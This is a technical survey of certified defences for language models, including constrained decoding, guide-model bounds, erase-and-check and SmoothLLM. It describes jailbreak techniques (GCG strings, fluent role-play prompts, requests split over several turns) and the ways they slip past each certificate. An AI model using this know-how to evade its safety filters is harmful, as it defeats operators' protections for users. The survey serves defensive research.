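An operator can get certainty about meaning by giving up free text. A decoding constraint can enforce any finite list of answers, so it could restrict the assistant to 300 answers that a pharmacist has read and approved. Because the attacker chooses the question, each answer has to be safe as a reply to any message. That rules out "Yes, that is fine" and favours sentences that make sense on their own, such as "The maximum dose of this medicine is 40 mg a day". The assistant would then have nothing useful to offer a customer whose question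 nobody anticipated.

Such a list needs to be enforced. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that small models often failed to pick a valid option when they were only instructed to in the prompt, and that a constraint raised one model's quality score by 0.35 in one test. Methods that reject whole answers based on their likelihood allow more freedom than a fixed list, but they only bound the probability of a bad answer.

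### How masking distorts the choice among permitted outputs

A mask allows any token that can still lead to a valid output, however improbable that output is. Suppose the right dose for a child is 4 mg, but the mask permits only doses on the pharmacy's list, which includes 10 and 40 but not 4. The model gives "4" a probability of 0.90, "10" 0.09 and "40" 0.01. After "4", it would stop with probability 0.999 and add "0" with probability 0.001. The mask allows "4" because 40 starts with it, then forbids stopping, so "0" must follow. The form therefore shows 40, ten times the right dose, with probability 0.91.

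Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define what the software should do instead. It should draw from the model's own distribution, restricted to valid texts and rescaled once:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) / (sum of P(y′ | x) over all y′ in R), for y in R

In the example, the valid texts have a total probability of 0.0009 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1009, and those that read 40 account for 0.0109. Q therefore gives 40 a probability of about 0.11 instead of 0.91. Q still gives 4 a probability of zero, so the list should include an option such as "ask the pharmacist" for when no listed dose fits.

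*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler case to show where the error comes from. A grammar permits 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1, and a model gives all 32 five-digit binary strings the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have probability 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and only zeros are allowed after it, so 00000 gets probability 1/2. In the product formula, 00000 has four Z values of 1/2, while every Z for the other valid strings is 1.

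Park and colleagues applied the same grammar to a real model, Mixtral, and asked it for a binary string ending in 1. Mixtral complied about 90% of the time without the constraint and 30% with it. This is consistent with the proof that masking never lowers a permitted answer's probability, because the unconstrained model also produced strings of other lengths, which the grammar forbids, and masking moved much of their probability to 00000.

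The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would go on to produce a valid text if it continued freely from there. Plain masking replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. In the dose example, c after "4" is only 0.001. Computing c exactly is intractable because it requires summing over all possible continuations. Park and colleagues propose a method, ASAp, that starts with plain masking and lowers its estimates of c with each sample it draws. A single sample is therefore no better than one from plain masking, but Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples goes to infinity.

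Later methods balance speed and closeness to Q differently. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) draws exactly from Q by discarding failed attempts and learning from them. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, it rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts. Their method estimates c with a small trained model. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, it came on average four to five times closer to Q than masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. These corrections can change which of the permitted doses the patient gets, but they don't affect the guarantee, since masking and Q both give invalid texts a probability of zero.

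### How good the permitted outputs are

Earlier studies reported that constraints made models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of that loss to differences in the prompt and the requested format. In their tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format stayed the same. Telling the decoder something about the answer, such as that it has exactly four letters, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Geng, Cooper and colleagues also found small gains on three reasoning tasks, for example from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics problems with the best engine.

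How much constrained decoding slows a model depends on the engine. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) measured waiting times 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on similar problems, with lower accuracy than a carefully optimised prompt. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%, while Outlines took up to 19.5 seconds to compile the most complex schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that such results describe the whole combination of model, prompt, decoder, schema and validator, so a pharmacy would need to measure its own.

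Outputs in a valid form often contain wrong values. Singh and colleagues, whose company has its own model in the ranking, asked 21 models to extract facts from text into a given schema. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and the best model reached 83.0%. The schemas were given only in the prompt. In the test on meeting transcripts, enforcing them changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Chavan found that constraints fully repaired errors such as a price written as text instead of a number. They did not help when a small model made only one of the two function calls a task required, because the schema accepted a single call. In another case, a constrained model filled in every required field of an email but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body.

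## Bounds on the probability of an output that hold for every prompt

Decoding constraints can make an output impossible, but only when a formal rule describes it. For free text, an operator can seek a weaker guarantee, which is a proof that the probability of a forbidden answer stays below a small number for every prompt. Checking prompts one at a time cannot provide this. The verifier in *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds that are certain for a single prompt, but its guarantees over a collection of prompts are only statistical. A proof for every prompt has to depend on something the attacker cannot influence, such as a second model that never receives the prompt.

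### Checking answers against a guide model

Emde and colleagues developed this approach for services with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. Their atomic certificate is an upper bound on the probability that the system gives a particular answer, whatever the prompt. Their domain certificate applies a single upper bound to every forbidden answer. The bounds should be small for forbidden answers and large for permitted ones, because a small bound on a permitted answer would stop the system from giving it.

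Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. L is a capable general model, which receives the prompt x as usual. G is the guide model, a small model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It receives the finished answer without the prompt and computes how probable that text is on its own. The operator chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. The software then works as follows:

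1. Draw an answer y from L, and count its tokens, N.
2. Return y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most k × N.
3. Otherwise discard y and try again, up to T attempts in total.
4. If no attempt passes, decline to answer.

Suppose the pharmacy trains G on its leaflets and its pharmacists' written advice, and sets k to 3 and T to 1. A 20-token answer passes if L gives it at most 2⁶⁰ times the probability that G does. The table compares two such answers, with invented probabilities.

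| | Advice about a medicine | Advice about tax |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability per token under L | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average probability per token under G | 1/8 | 1/256 |
| L(y \| x) / G(y) | 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ |
| Result | accepted | rejected |
| Bound over all prompts | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰ |

### Why no prompt can exceed the bound

On any one attempt, L draws the answer y with probability L(y | x). If y fails the test, the system does not return it. If y passes, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), because that is what passing means. Either way, the chance of returning y on that attempt is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Adding up the T attempts gives a bound for the whole system, M:

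M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for every prompt x.

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound. An attacker can find a prompt that raises L(y | x), but as Emde and colleagues point out, the software rejects y if L(y | x) rises above the threshold. The tax advice in the table passes only on prompts where L had at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of writing it.

The proof assumes nothing about how well L resists jailbreaks, but it requires that the attacker cannot change G or the threshold, and that the software computes L(y | x) for the distribution it samples from. If an operator lowered the sampling temperature but still computed the probabilities at the old temperature, the bound could fail.

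The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the ratio does. If L gives each token of a good answer twice the probability that G does, the ratio is 2 for one token and 2¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, so a fixed limit would reject long answers however good they were. Short forbidden answers therefore get weak bounds. The bound on the tax advice shrinks by a factor of 32 with each token, so it would be about one in a thousand if the advice were two tokens long. In their medical tests, Emde and colleagues concentrated on answers of at least 10 tokens.

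### The precursor in copyright protection

The idea of bounding one model by another comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They wanted to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. For each protected work they take a "safe" model S trained without access to it. In the strictest version of their definition, a model P is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every answer,

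P(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × S(y | x).

S could reproduce a long work only by an extraordinary coincidence, so P will rarely do so either. To avoid training a separate safe model for every work, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. Their algorithm CP-k draws answers from P until one has a log-ratio of at most k to each safe model.

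In this scheme, the safe model receives the prompt. If a user pastes in a text and asks for a copy, the safe model prints it, so the bound allows P to print it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, comparing it to pasting a text into a word processor. It would be a loophole for a service that has to stay on topic. Emde and colleagues close it by leaving the prompt out of G.

CP-k repeats until it accepts an output, so its bound contains the factor 1/ν(x), where ν(x) is the probability that a single attempt succeeds on prompt x. A very low acceptance rate therefore weakens the bound. VALID makes at most T attempts, and the fixed number T replaces 1/ν(x) in its bound.

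### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and G had 184 million parameters. They trained G on about 200,000 question-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical data set, and then on L's answers to such questions. The off-topic answers came from a general reading-comprehension data set, excluding its medical categories.

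The tests used a value of k at which the system blocked 10% of legitimate answers (the false refusal rate). With this k, 95% of the off-topic samples in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median off-topic answer in the medical test, the bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that L gave the answer on an ordinary prompt.

A lower k tightens the bounds but blocks more good answers. With a single attempt, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ over the medical test's off-topic samples came with a false refusal rate of 15%. Emde and colleagues measured the effect on usefulness with the PubMedQA benchmark, counting a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the data set's full written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

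The score at 10⁻¹⁰ is probably more relevant, because the busy service in Emde and colleagues' example needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹. A certificate at 10⁻⁵ would allow a single text to appear more than 3,000 times a year on that service if every request came from an attacker.

The guide's training text also has to resemble the questions people ask. On medical questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the score was 14.1% at a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Even at a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, it was only 37.1%. Emde and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences between the MMLU questions and G's training text, and expect training G on similar questions to help.

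Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false refusal rate for k above 2, while making the bound only five times larger. Running a small in-domain model by itself would avoid the comparison, but such models are much less capable. On an artificial task with sequences of characters, the small model produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

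### What a bound on single answers leaves open

The atomic certificates in these tests are proofs, but the domain certificate is partly an estimate because it is based on a finite sample of off-topic answers. An attacker can aim for an off-topic answer outside the sample that has a weaker bound.

A more serious limitation is that each certificate covers one exact text. Suppose an off-topic answer has 40 places where either of two words would fit. It then has 2⁴⁰ versions, about 1.1 trillion. If each version has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 110, which is no guarantee because no probability can exceed 1. To keep the total below 10⁻⁹, each version would need a bound of about 10⁻²¹.

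The actual probability of failure can also be high. Suppose some prompt made L always output one of the 2⁴⁰ versions, each with equal probability. Each version would have a probability of about 10⁻¹², which is below its limit of 10⁻¹⁰. With one attempt allowed, VALID would accept whichever version L produced, so the system would give the off-topic answer every time without violating any certificate. The proof does not rule this out, though it is unknown whether any real prompt comes close.

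Adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers of N tokens limits their total probability to 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N), where G(F_N) is the chance that the guide model, running on its own, writes one of them. No prompt can change G(F_N), and an operator could try to estimate it by sampling from G. But with the pharmacy's settings and 20-token answers, G(F_N) would have to be below about 10⁻²⁷ to keep the total under 10⁻⁹, and no feasible number of samples could show that.

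A lower threshold would help only up to a point. Suppose the assistant must almost always answer a million questions correctly, and each has a different answer. The probabilities that G gives to these answers add up to at most 1, so at least one answer has a probability of at most one in a million. The system can give that answer reliably only if its bound is at least about a million times G's probability. Any bound of this type therefore has to be looser when the assistant can give more distinct answers.

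The certificate also applies to only one request at a time. If an attacker sends n requests, the chance of getting a given text at least once is at most n times the bound for one request, which is easy to account for. Information that accumulates over many answers is harder to control. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that, however small k is, a model can be k-near access-free and still let a user reconstruct the entire training data with enough queries, because each answer can leak up to k bits. VALID's certificate similarly does not cover a text that a user assembles from several permitted answers.

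### True and false answers within the domain

Leaving the prompt out of G makes the proof work, but then G cannot be used to check whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer when a user asks how often a tax report is due, so the system might also accept it as an answer to "How often should I shower?" They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answers, so that the text G receives would include the subject.

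G is also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones on the same subject. The pharmacy's leaflets contain many sentences like "Take 40 mg a day", and some give 80 mg for other medicines. If G gives the 80 mg sentence a tenth of the probability of the 40 mg one, the bound on the overdose is only ten times lower than the bound on the correct advice. No threshold could block the overdose and reliably allow the correct advice. Emde and colleagues make a similar general point: the method probably cannot "align" a model and can only "shush" it. The pharmacy could use VALID to keep its assistant from giving tax advice, but not to enforce the dose limit in its written advice.

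### Bounds relative to models that receive the prompt

Other methods also give the reference models the prompt, which helps them evaluate an answer. The resulting bounds hold for every prompt, but only relative to the reference models' behavior on that prompt.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) present an algorithm that combines several models without knowing which of them are safe. On each attempt, the algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the answer's probability under each model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, so it usually rejects an answer that only one model is likely to give. After R failed attempts, it abstains. They prove that, for every prompt and every set of unsafe answers, the chance that the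 algorithm gives an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

This bound covers whole sets of answers, so rewording a forbidden answer does not weaken it. Suppose there are three models, s is 2 and R is 10. If one model always gives a forbidden answer to some prompt and the other two do so one time in a million, the bound is one in 100,000. But if a jailbreak works half the time on all three, the bound is 5, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks work across many models, and expect the method to be more useful against backdoors planted in a minority of them. They also warn that even harmless language models may agree so rarely on the probability of an answer that the algorithm mostly abstains. Their experiments used artificial distributions and image generation. A follow-up, *Towards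 Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a step that excludes models the algorithm identifies as unsafe for a given task.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the waste of rejecting whole answers by adjusting each token's probabilities during generation. It mixes the distributions of a "risky" model and a safe one trained on openly licensed text, and chooses the weights so that the mixture stays within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the safe model. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the mixture's probabilities and the safe model's. The divergences add up along the text, so limits on single tokens combine into a limit K for the whole answer. The method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the risky model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, it took about 1.1 times as long as running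 that model alone.

Limiting the average log-ratio gives a much weaker guarantee than limiting the maximum. If the safe model writes some forbidden text with a probability of one in a billion, a maximum log-ratio of 10 bits limits the combined model to about one in a million. An average of 10 bits allows a probability of up to about 0.37, because the forbidden text alone can use up the whole limit. He et al. also show that their guarantee holds for the maximum. The average may be good enough for copyright, where the main concern is ordinary users who copy by accident, but the maximum matters against an attacker who wants one particular text.

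### "Almost surely safe" generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a score for harm instead of a reference model. It treats text generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each choice adds a token. A task cost measures how unhelpful the finished answer is, and a nonnegative safety cost measures the harm each token adds. The total safety cost must stay within a budget d.

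The usual way to solve such problems limits the average cost, so some answers can exceed the budget if others stay well below it. To limit every answer, Ji and colleagues make the remaining budget z part of the state:

z₀ = d, and z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

Here c_t is the safety cost of the token chosen at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, with values below 1 giving later costs less weight. If z falls to zero or below, the task cost becomes infinite. For example, with a budget of 10 and no discounting, an answer whose first two sentences cost 3 and 4 has a budget of 3 left. A third sentence that costs 5 would make the task cost infinite, so the system has to find one that costs less than 3 or stop.

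The theorem concerns the policy, or rule for choosing tokens, with the lowest expected cost. If that cost is finite, the policy stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. This is because exhausting the budget has infinite cost, so a policy with even a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so would have infinite expected cost. The lowest expected cost can be finite only if there is some way to answer within the budget. A refusal would normally be enough, as long as its safety cost is low.

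The working system, InferenceGuard, only approximates this policy, and it uses a large finite penalty instead of the infinite one. It samples several continuations from the unchanged model, keeps the best-scoring ones, and repeats the process until the answers are complete. When the safety cost is available only for complete answers, a small trained network predicts from the model's internal states whether the answer will stay within the budget.

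Ji and colleagues tested the system on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, with a budget of 10. All the answers from Beaver-7B-v3, a model that already had safety training, stayed within the budget, as did 91.04% of those from Alpaca-7B, which had none. The theorem says that the optimal policy would almost surely stay within the budget, but the search did not find that policy. The data set has 3,400 test prompts. If Ji and colleagues used them all and they were independent, Beaver's perfect score would show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.16%.

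An operator can get the same guarantee more easily by withholding every answer whose total cost exceeds the budget. But InferenceGuard looks for a helpful answer within the budget, so the operator has to withhold fewer answers.

Either way, the guarantee applies to the cost, not to harm itself. In the experiments, a learned model assigned the cost, and the reported safety rates use the same score that the search is designed to keep low. An answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless therefore counts as safe in both the theorem and the measurements. If the pharmacy's cost model gave "Take two 20 mg tablets in the morning and two more at night" a cost of zero, the system could recommend this overdose every time and still count as almost surely safe.

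Ji and colleagues plan to examine in future work whether their guarantees hold against jailbreaks. The theorem does not distinguish ordinary prompts from hostile ones, so it should still apply. The cost model is more likely to fail because its input includes the prompt, so an attacker can try to influence the score as well as the answer. The guide model in VALID does not take the prompt as input.

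## Certificates that hold for a limited number of edits to a prompt

A certificate can cover all prompts within a fixed number of edits of a starting prompt, rather than every possible prompt. This narrower scope makes it possible to prove guarantees about filters that read the attacker's text. The approach comes from research on image classifiers.

### Randomized smoothing for images

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a tight guarantee for an image classification technique. The technique adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value in many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

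Suppose a share p of the noisy copies get the label "cat". An attacker then alters the image by a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the share of votes for "cat" is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

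The bound holds because noisy copies of the original and altered images come from overlapping distributions, so a small alteration can change only a limited share of the votes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula by finding the worst classifier that gives "cat" a share p of the votes on the original image. That classifier's boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. No classifier with the same p can do worse, so the proof works for any network. The software can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

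Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave both the right label and a certificate covering every change smaller than 0.5 for 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A change of size 0.5 could shift one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or shift many pixels by much smaller amounts.

### Why distance is a poorer guide for text

The distance between two texts is usually measured as the number of tokens that differ. A small distance is a much weaker sign of shared meaning for texts than for images, which nearly always show the same thing when they are close. Changing one token turns "Take 40 mg a day" into an overdose, "Take 80 mg a day". The same overdose can be recommended in almost entirely different words, as in "Take two 20 mg tablets in the morning and two more at night". Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety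 against Adversarial Prompting* points out that a user who attacks a chatbot does not need to hide the changes from a human, and that the added text can be longer than the request itself.

Chen and colleagues quantify the limit on how many edits a certificate can cover. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a harmful request harmless. An accurate detector cannot flag every text within K edits of the request, because at least one of them is harmless. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, K is 2, so a certificate can cover at most one edit. They annotated 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and estimated the average limit at 2.12 tokens.

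Their own certificates come close to this limit. In one version, the software hides each token with probability β and asks a language model whether the remaining text is harmful. If an attacker has changed d tokens, the software hides all of them with probability β^d, and the altered prompt then looks the same as the original. So if the detector flags a share p of the copies of the original, it flags at least

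p − (1 − β^d)

of the copies of the altered prompt. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, this can never exceed 1%, which is useless for a majority vote. Chen and colleagues therefore flag a prompt if the detector flags at least 4.6 in 100,000 of its copies. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average edit budget was 2.00 tokens. Even a detector that flagged every copy could not get beyond four, because 0.1⁵ is below the threshold. In a check on some of the configurations, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average budget to zero.

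A certificate that covers edits of up to two tokens will not stop many attackers. Applying such a low threshold would also take tens of thousands of detector runs per message, and computing the certificates took a million.

### Erase-and-check

Filters for harmful requests have an advantage over image classifiers because a user who attacks the filter gains only by making a harmful request look safe, not by making a safe one look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* uses this to replace the majority vote with a rule that one flag is enough to block a prompt. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from the prompt in every way the threat model requires, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version.

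Suppose the pharmacy's filter flags "Tell me to take 80 mg a day". An attacker finds 12 tokens of gibberish that make the filter miss the request when added to the end. With d = 20, the software also checks the message without its last 12 tokens, which is the original request. The filter flags that request, so the software blocks the message, whichever 12 tokens the attacker chose.

The general proof is just as short. Let P be a harmful prompt and A an attack string of at most d tokens. When the software receives P followed by A, one of the remainders it checks is exactly P. It is therefore at least as likely to block the attacked prompt as the filter is to flag P. Averaged over a set of harmful prompts, this gives

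share of attacked prompts blocked ≥ share of unaltered prompts flagged.

The certified detection rate is thus the rate at which the filter detects unaltered harmful prompts. An operator can measure it without running any attacks, and it is the same for every budget. A majority vote over the same remainders could certify attack strings of at most d/2 tokens.

The proof also holds when the attacker inserts tokens elsewhere in the prompt, but the software must then check more remainders. The table gives the number of checks for a message that is 40 tokens long, counting the attacker's tokens.

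| Where the attacker may add tokens | Budget d | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered | 6 | about 4.6 million |
| Scattered | 20 | about 620 billion |

For a message of n tokens, the number is d + 1 for additions at the end and at most nd + 1 for one block. It grows as (nd)² for two blocks and nᵈ for scattered tokens.

The paper tested two filters. Llama 2, prompted to label requests, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified rates. For comparison, the paper cites earlier work in which a 20-token attack string reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%. Because DistilBERT's test set was small, its perfect score shows with 99% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 4.3% of similar requests,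 by the Clopper–Pearson formula.

Each additional check is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. When the software checked for up to 30 tokens added at the end of a prompt, the Llama 2 version passed at least 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version at least 98%. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the software checked for blocks added anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT's accuracy fell less, probably because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts. With a budget of six scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version passed 99.2% of safe prompts but took 28 seconds per prompt.

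These results probably overstate how well the method works. The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens and were about subjects such as Halloween and Marie Curie, which are easy to tell apart from requests for bombs. A pharmacy's legitimate questions are much closer to the harmful ones. If a customer writes "Tell me to take 80 mg a day only if that is safe", the software deletes the end, flags what remains and blocks the message. It has to block it because the certificate covers every ending of up to 20 tokens, including those that make the request harmless.

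The certificate also does not stop an attacker from getting a safe message blocked. This matters little when the user is the attacker, but a third party could plant a harmful request in a web page to make the assistant reject a customer's question about that page.

The paper also reports tests of faster versions that skip most of the checks. One checked a random 30% of the remainders and caught more than 90% of attacked prompts. However, the proof doesn't cover these versions, because they may skip the one remainder in which only the adversarial text has been erased.

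### SmoothLLM and its two certificates

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the voting idea to text in a different way. It starts from GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. These strings are fragile. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a string's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response from the majority group. The method does not require locating the attack string or detecting whether the prompt contains one.

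The certificate depends on an assumption about the attack, which Robey and colleagues call "simplifying". An attack string is k-unstable if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Let a be the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy. Each copy is then like a flip of a biased coin, as a restatement of the proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts it, so the chance that the defence succeeds is

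C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)^(N−t), added up for every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

SmoothLLM's certificate is of a weaker kind than Cohen and colleagues' or erase-and-check's, which cover every edit an attacker can make within the budget. In SmoothLLM's certificate, k counts the changes that the defence makes, and the proof does not cover an attacker who finds a string that withstands more of these changes.

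*Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models, and found that attack success declined gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero. The paper therefore calls a string (k, ε)-unstable if it still works with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. For GCG on Llama 2, with randomly chosen characters replaced one by one, the fitted success rate after k changes was

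0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This falls below 5% at k = 5.49, so the paper sets k = 6 and ε = 0.05. It then considers a prompt of 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the attack string. The software changes 24 characters in each of ten copies:

- On average, 10 of the 24 changes land in the attack string. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives a probability of 0.978 that at least 6 do.
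- The attack then fails with probability at least 0.95, so a is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.
- With ten copies, the formula gives a success probability of at least 0.99998 for the defence.

The paper's target was 95%, which three copies would already exceed, at 98.6%.

The figure of 0.99998 is not reliable, though, because ε is defined for a single attack string, while the fitted curve is an average over many. Suppose one string in 20 survives any change the software makes and the rest always fail. The average success rate is then 5%, as the calculation assumes, but voting cannot stop the strings that survive, so the defence fails one time in 20 instead of two times in 100,000. An attacker who finds one of these strings can also keep using it. The average also appears to include strings that did not work even unchanged, because the curve gives a success rate of only about 31% when extended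 to zero changes.

The paper's other fitted curve gives a different result. When the software replaces a block of consecutive characters, the success rate is

0.165 × e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427.

This curve levels off at about 4.3% and falls to 5% only at k = 28. The theorem requires k to be no larger than the number of characters the software changes, which is 24, so it gives no certificate for ε = 0.05.

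The paper suggests k = 10 and ε = 0.10 for this curve. But in the same 240-character prompt, a block of 24 characters misses the attack string in 117 of its 217 possible positions. If copies with fewer than 10 changes in the string count as failures, the guaranteed minimum for a is only about 0.38, and for the success rate of a ten-copy vote it is only about 31%. The paper gets a better bound by using the fitted curve for those copies too, but that makes the certificate depend even more on the average.

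SmoothLLM has looked more robust in attack tests than in these calculations. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attack full access to the defended system and let it add 20 tokens. Three open models refused none of 50 harmful requests without a defence and 62% to 68% with SmoothLLM. But Chen and colleagues treat such figures as loose upper limits on robustness, because SmoothLLM's random changes can make a successful prompt harder to find without making it less effective.

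### Attacks that are not small edits

The main objection to edit budgets is that an attacker can start from a request that the filter does not detect. For example, the message "My doctor has doubled my tablets, so write out my new daily schedule" could lead the pharmacy's assistant to recommend 80 mg. If the filter misses this message, deleting a few tokens is unlikely to turn it into one that the filter detects, so the certificate for erase-and-check does not apply.

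*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check on 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were fluent text, such as role-play, with no separate attack string to delete. Across six open models, the average attack success rate was 13.33% without a defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The rate for erase-and-check was the same whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the defences, so an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

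Results varied widely around these averages. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. With SmoothLLM, Phi-4's count rose to 38 and Granite's fell to 49. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos can make a model less likely to refuse. Phi-4's increase would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest of 30, so the result needs replicating.

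Some of the other changes are probably noise or effects of the test setup. For example, DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, even though a filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model more compliant. The test is still good evidence that neither defence helps much against attacks of this kind.

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. When Pratap and colleagues did this over four turns in monitored conversations, the attacks succeeded 42.10% of the time. The four models that had refused all single-message attacks each complied with some of the four-turn ones. A guarantee that covers a limited number of edits to one message does not cover a request split across several harmless-looking messages.

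Defenders of these certificates can reply that each one specifies exactly which attacks it covers. Erase-and-check removes an easy, automated method of attack, and the paper lists changes to the harmful request itself as future work. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* also fits its curves to PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request to be more persuasive. PAIR's success rate generally declined more slowly and levelled off higher, so an operator would need a larger k or have to accept a larger ε. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that a stated condition is an advantage, because an operator can check it before relying on the defence.

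This reply is convincing for automated attack strings, but less convincing for a service whose users can copy a fluent jailbreak from a public forum. An operator can extend erase-and-check's coverage by improving the filter, because erase-and-check also catches nearby variants of each request the filter recognises. But most of the protection against fluent attacks then comes from the filter's ability to recognise them, which the certificate does not cover.

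### Certificates for changes of meaning

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate that holds for a limited number of changed tokens, so it does not cover a thorough paraphrase, even though the method is called "Certified Semantic Smoothing". The method makes several copies of the prompt, keeps the system prompt intact in each, and hides a random selection of the user's tokens. It then takes a majority vote across the copies on whether the request is harmful. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the model to cope with the hidden tokens, so the method is not purely an inference-time control.

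The paper reports an average budget of 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the user's tokens, but its proof does not support this figure. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the tokens that the attacker changed. The theorem requires the winning label's lead, as a share of the votes, to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof requires it to exceed 2(1 − ρ), which is stricter. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because the lead cannot be greater than 1. The changed token appears in 70% of the copies and could flip the vote in all of them, which is enough to change the result.

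At this setting, then, the proof certifies no edits. Even the condition in the theorem would allow at most seven edits with the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used. If each copy kept only 10% of the tokens, the proof could certify up to six edits, but the model scored 34.2% on the MMLU benchmark at that setting, about half its score with 90% of the tokens.

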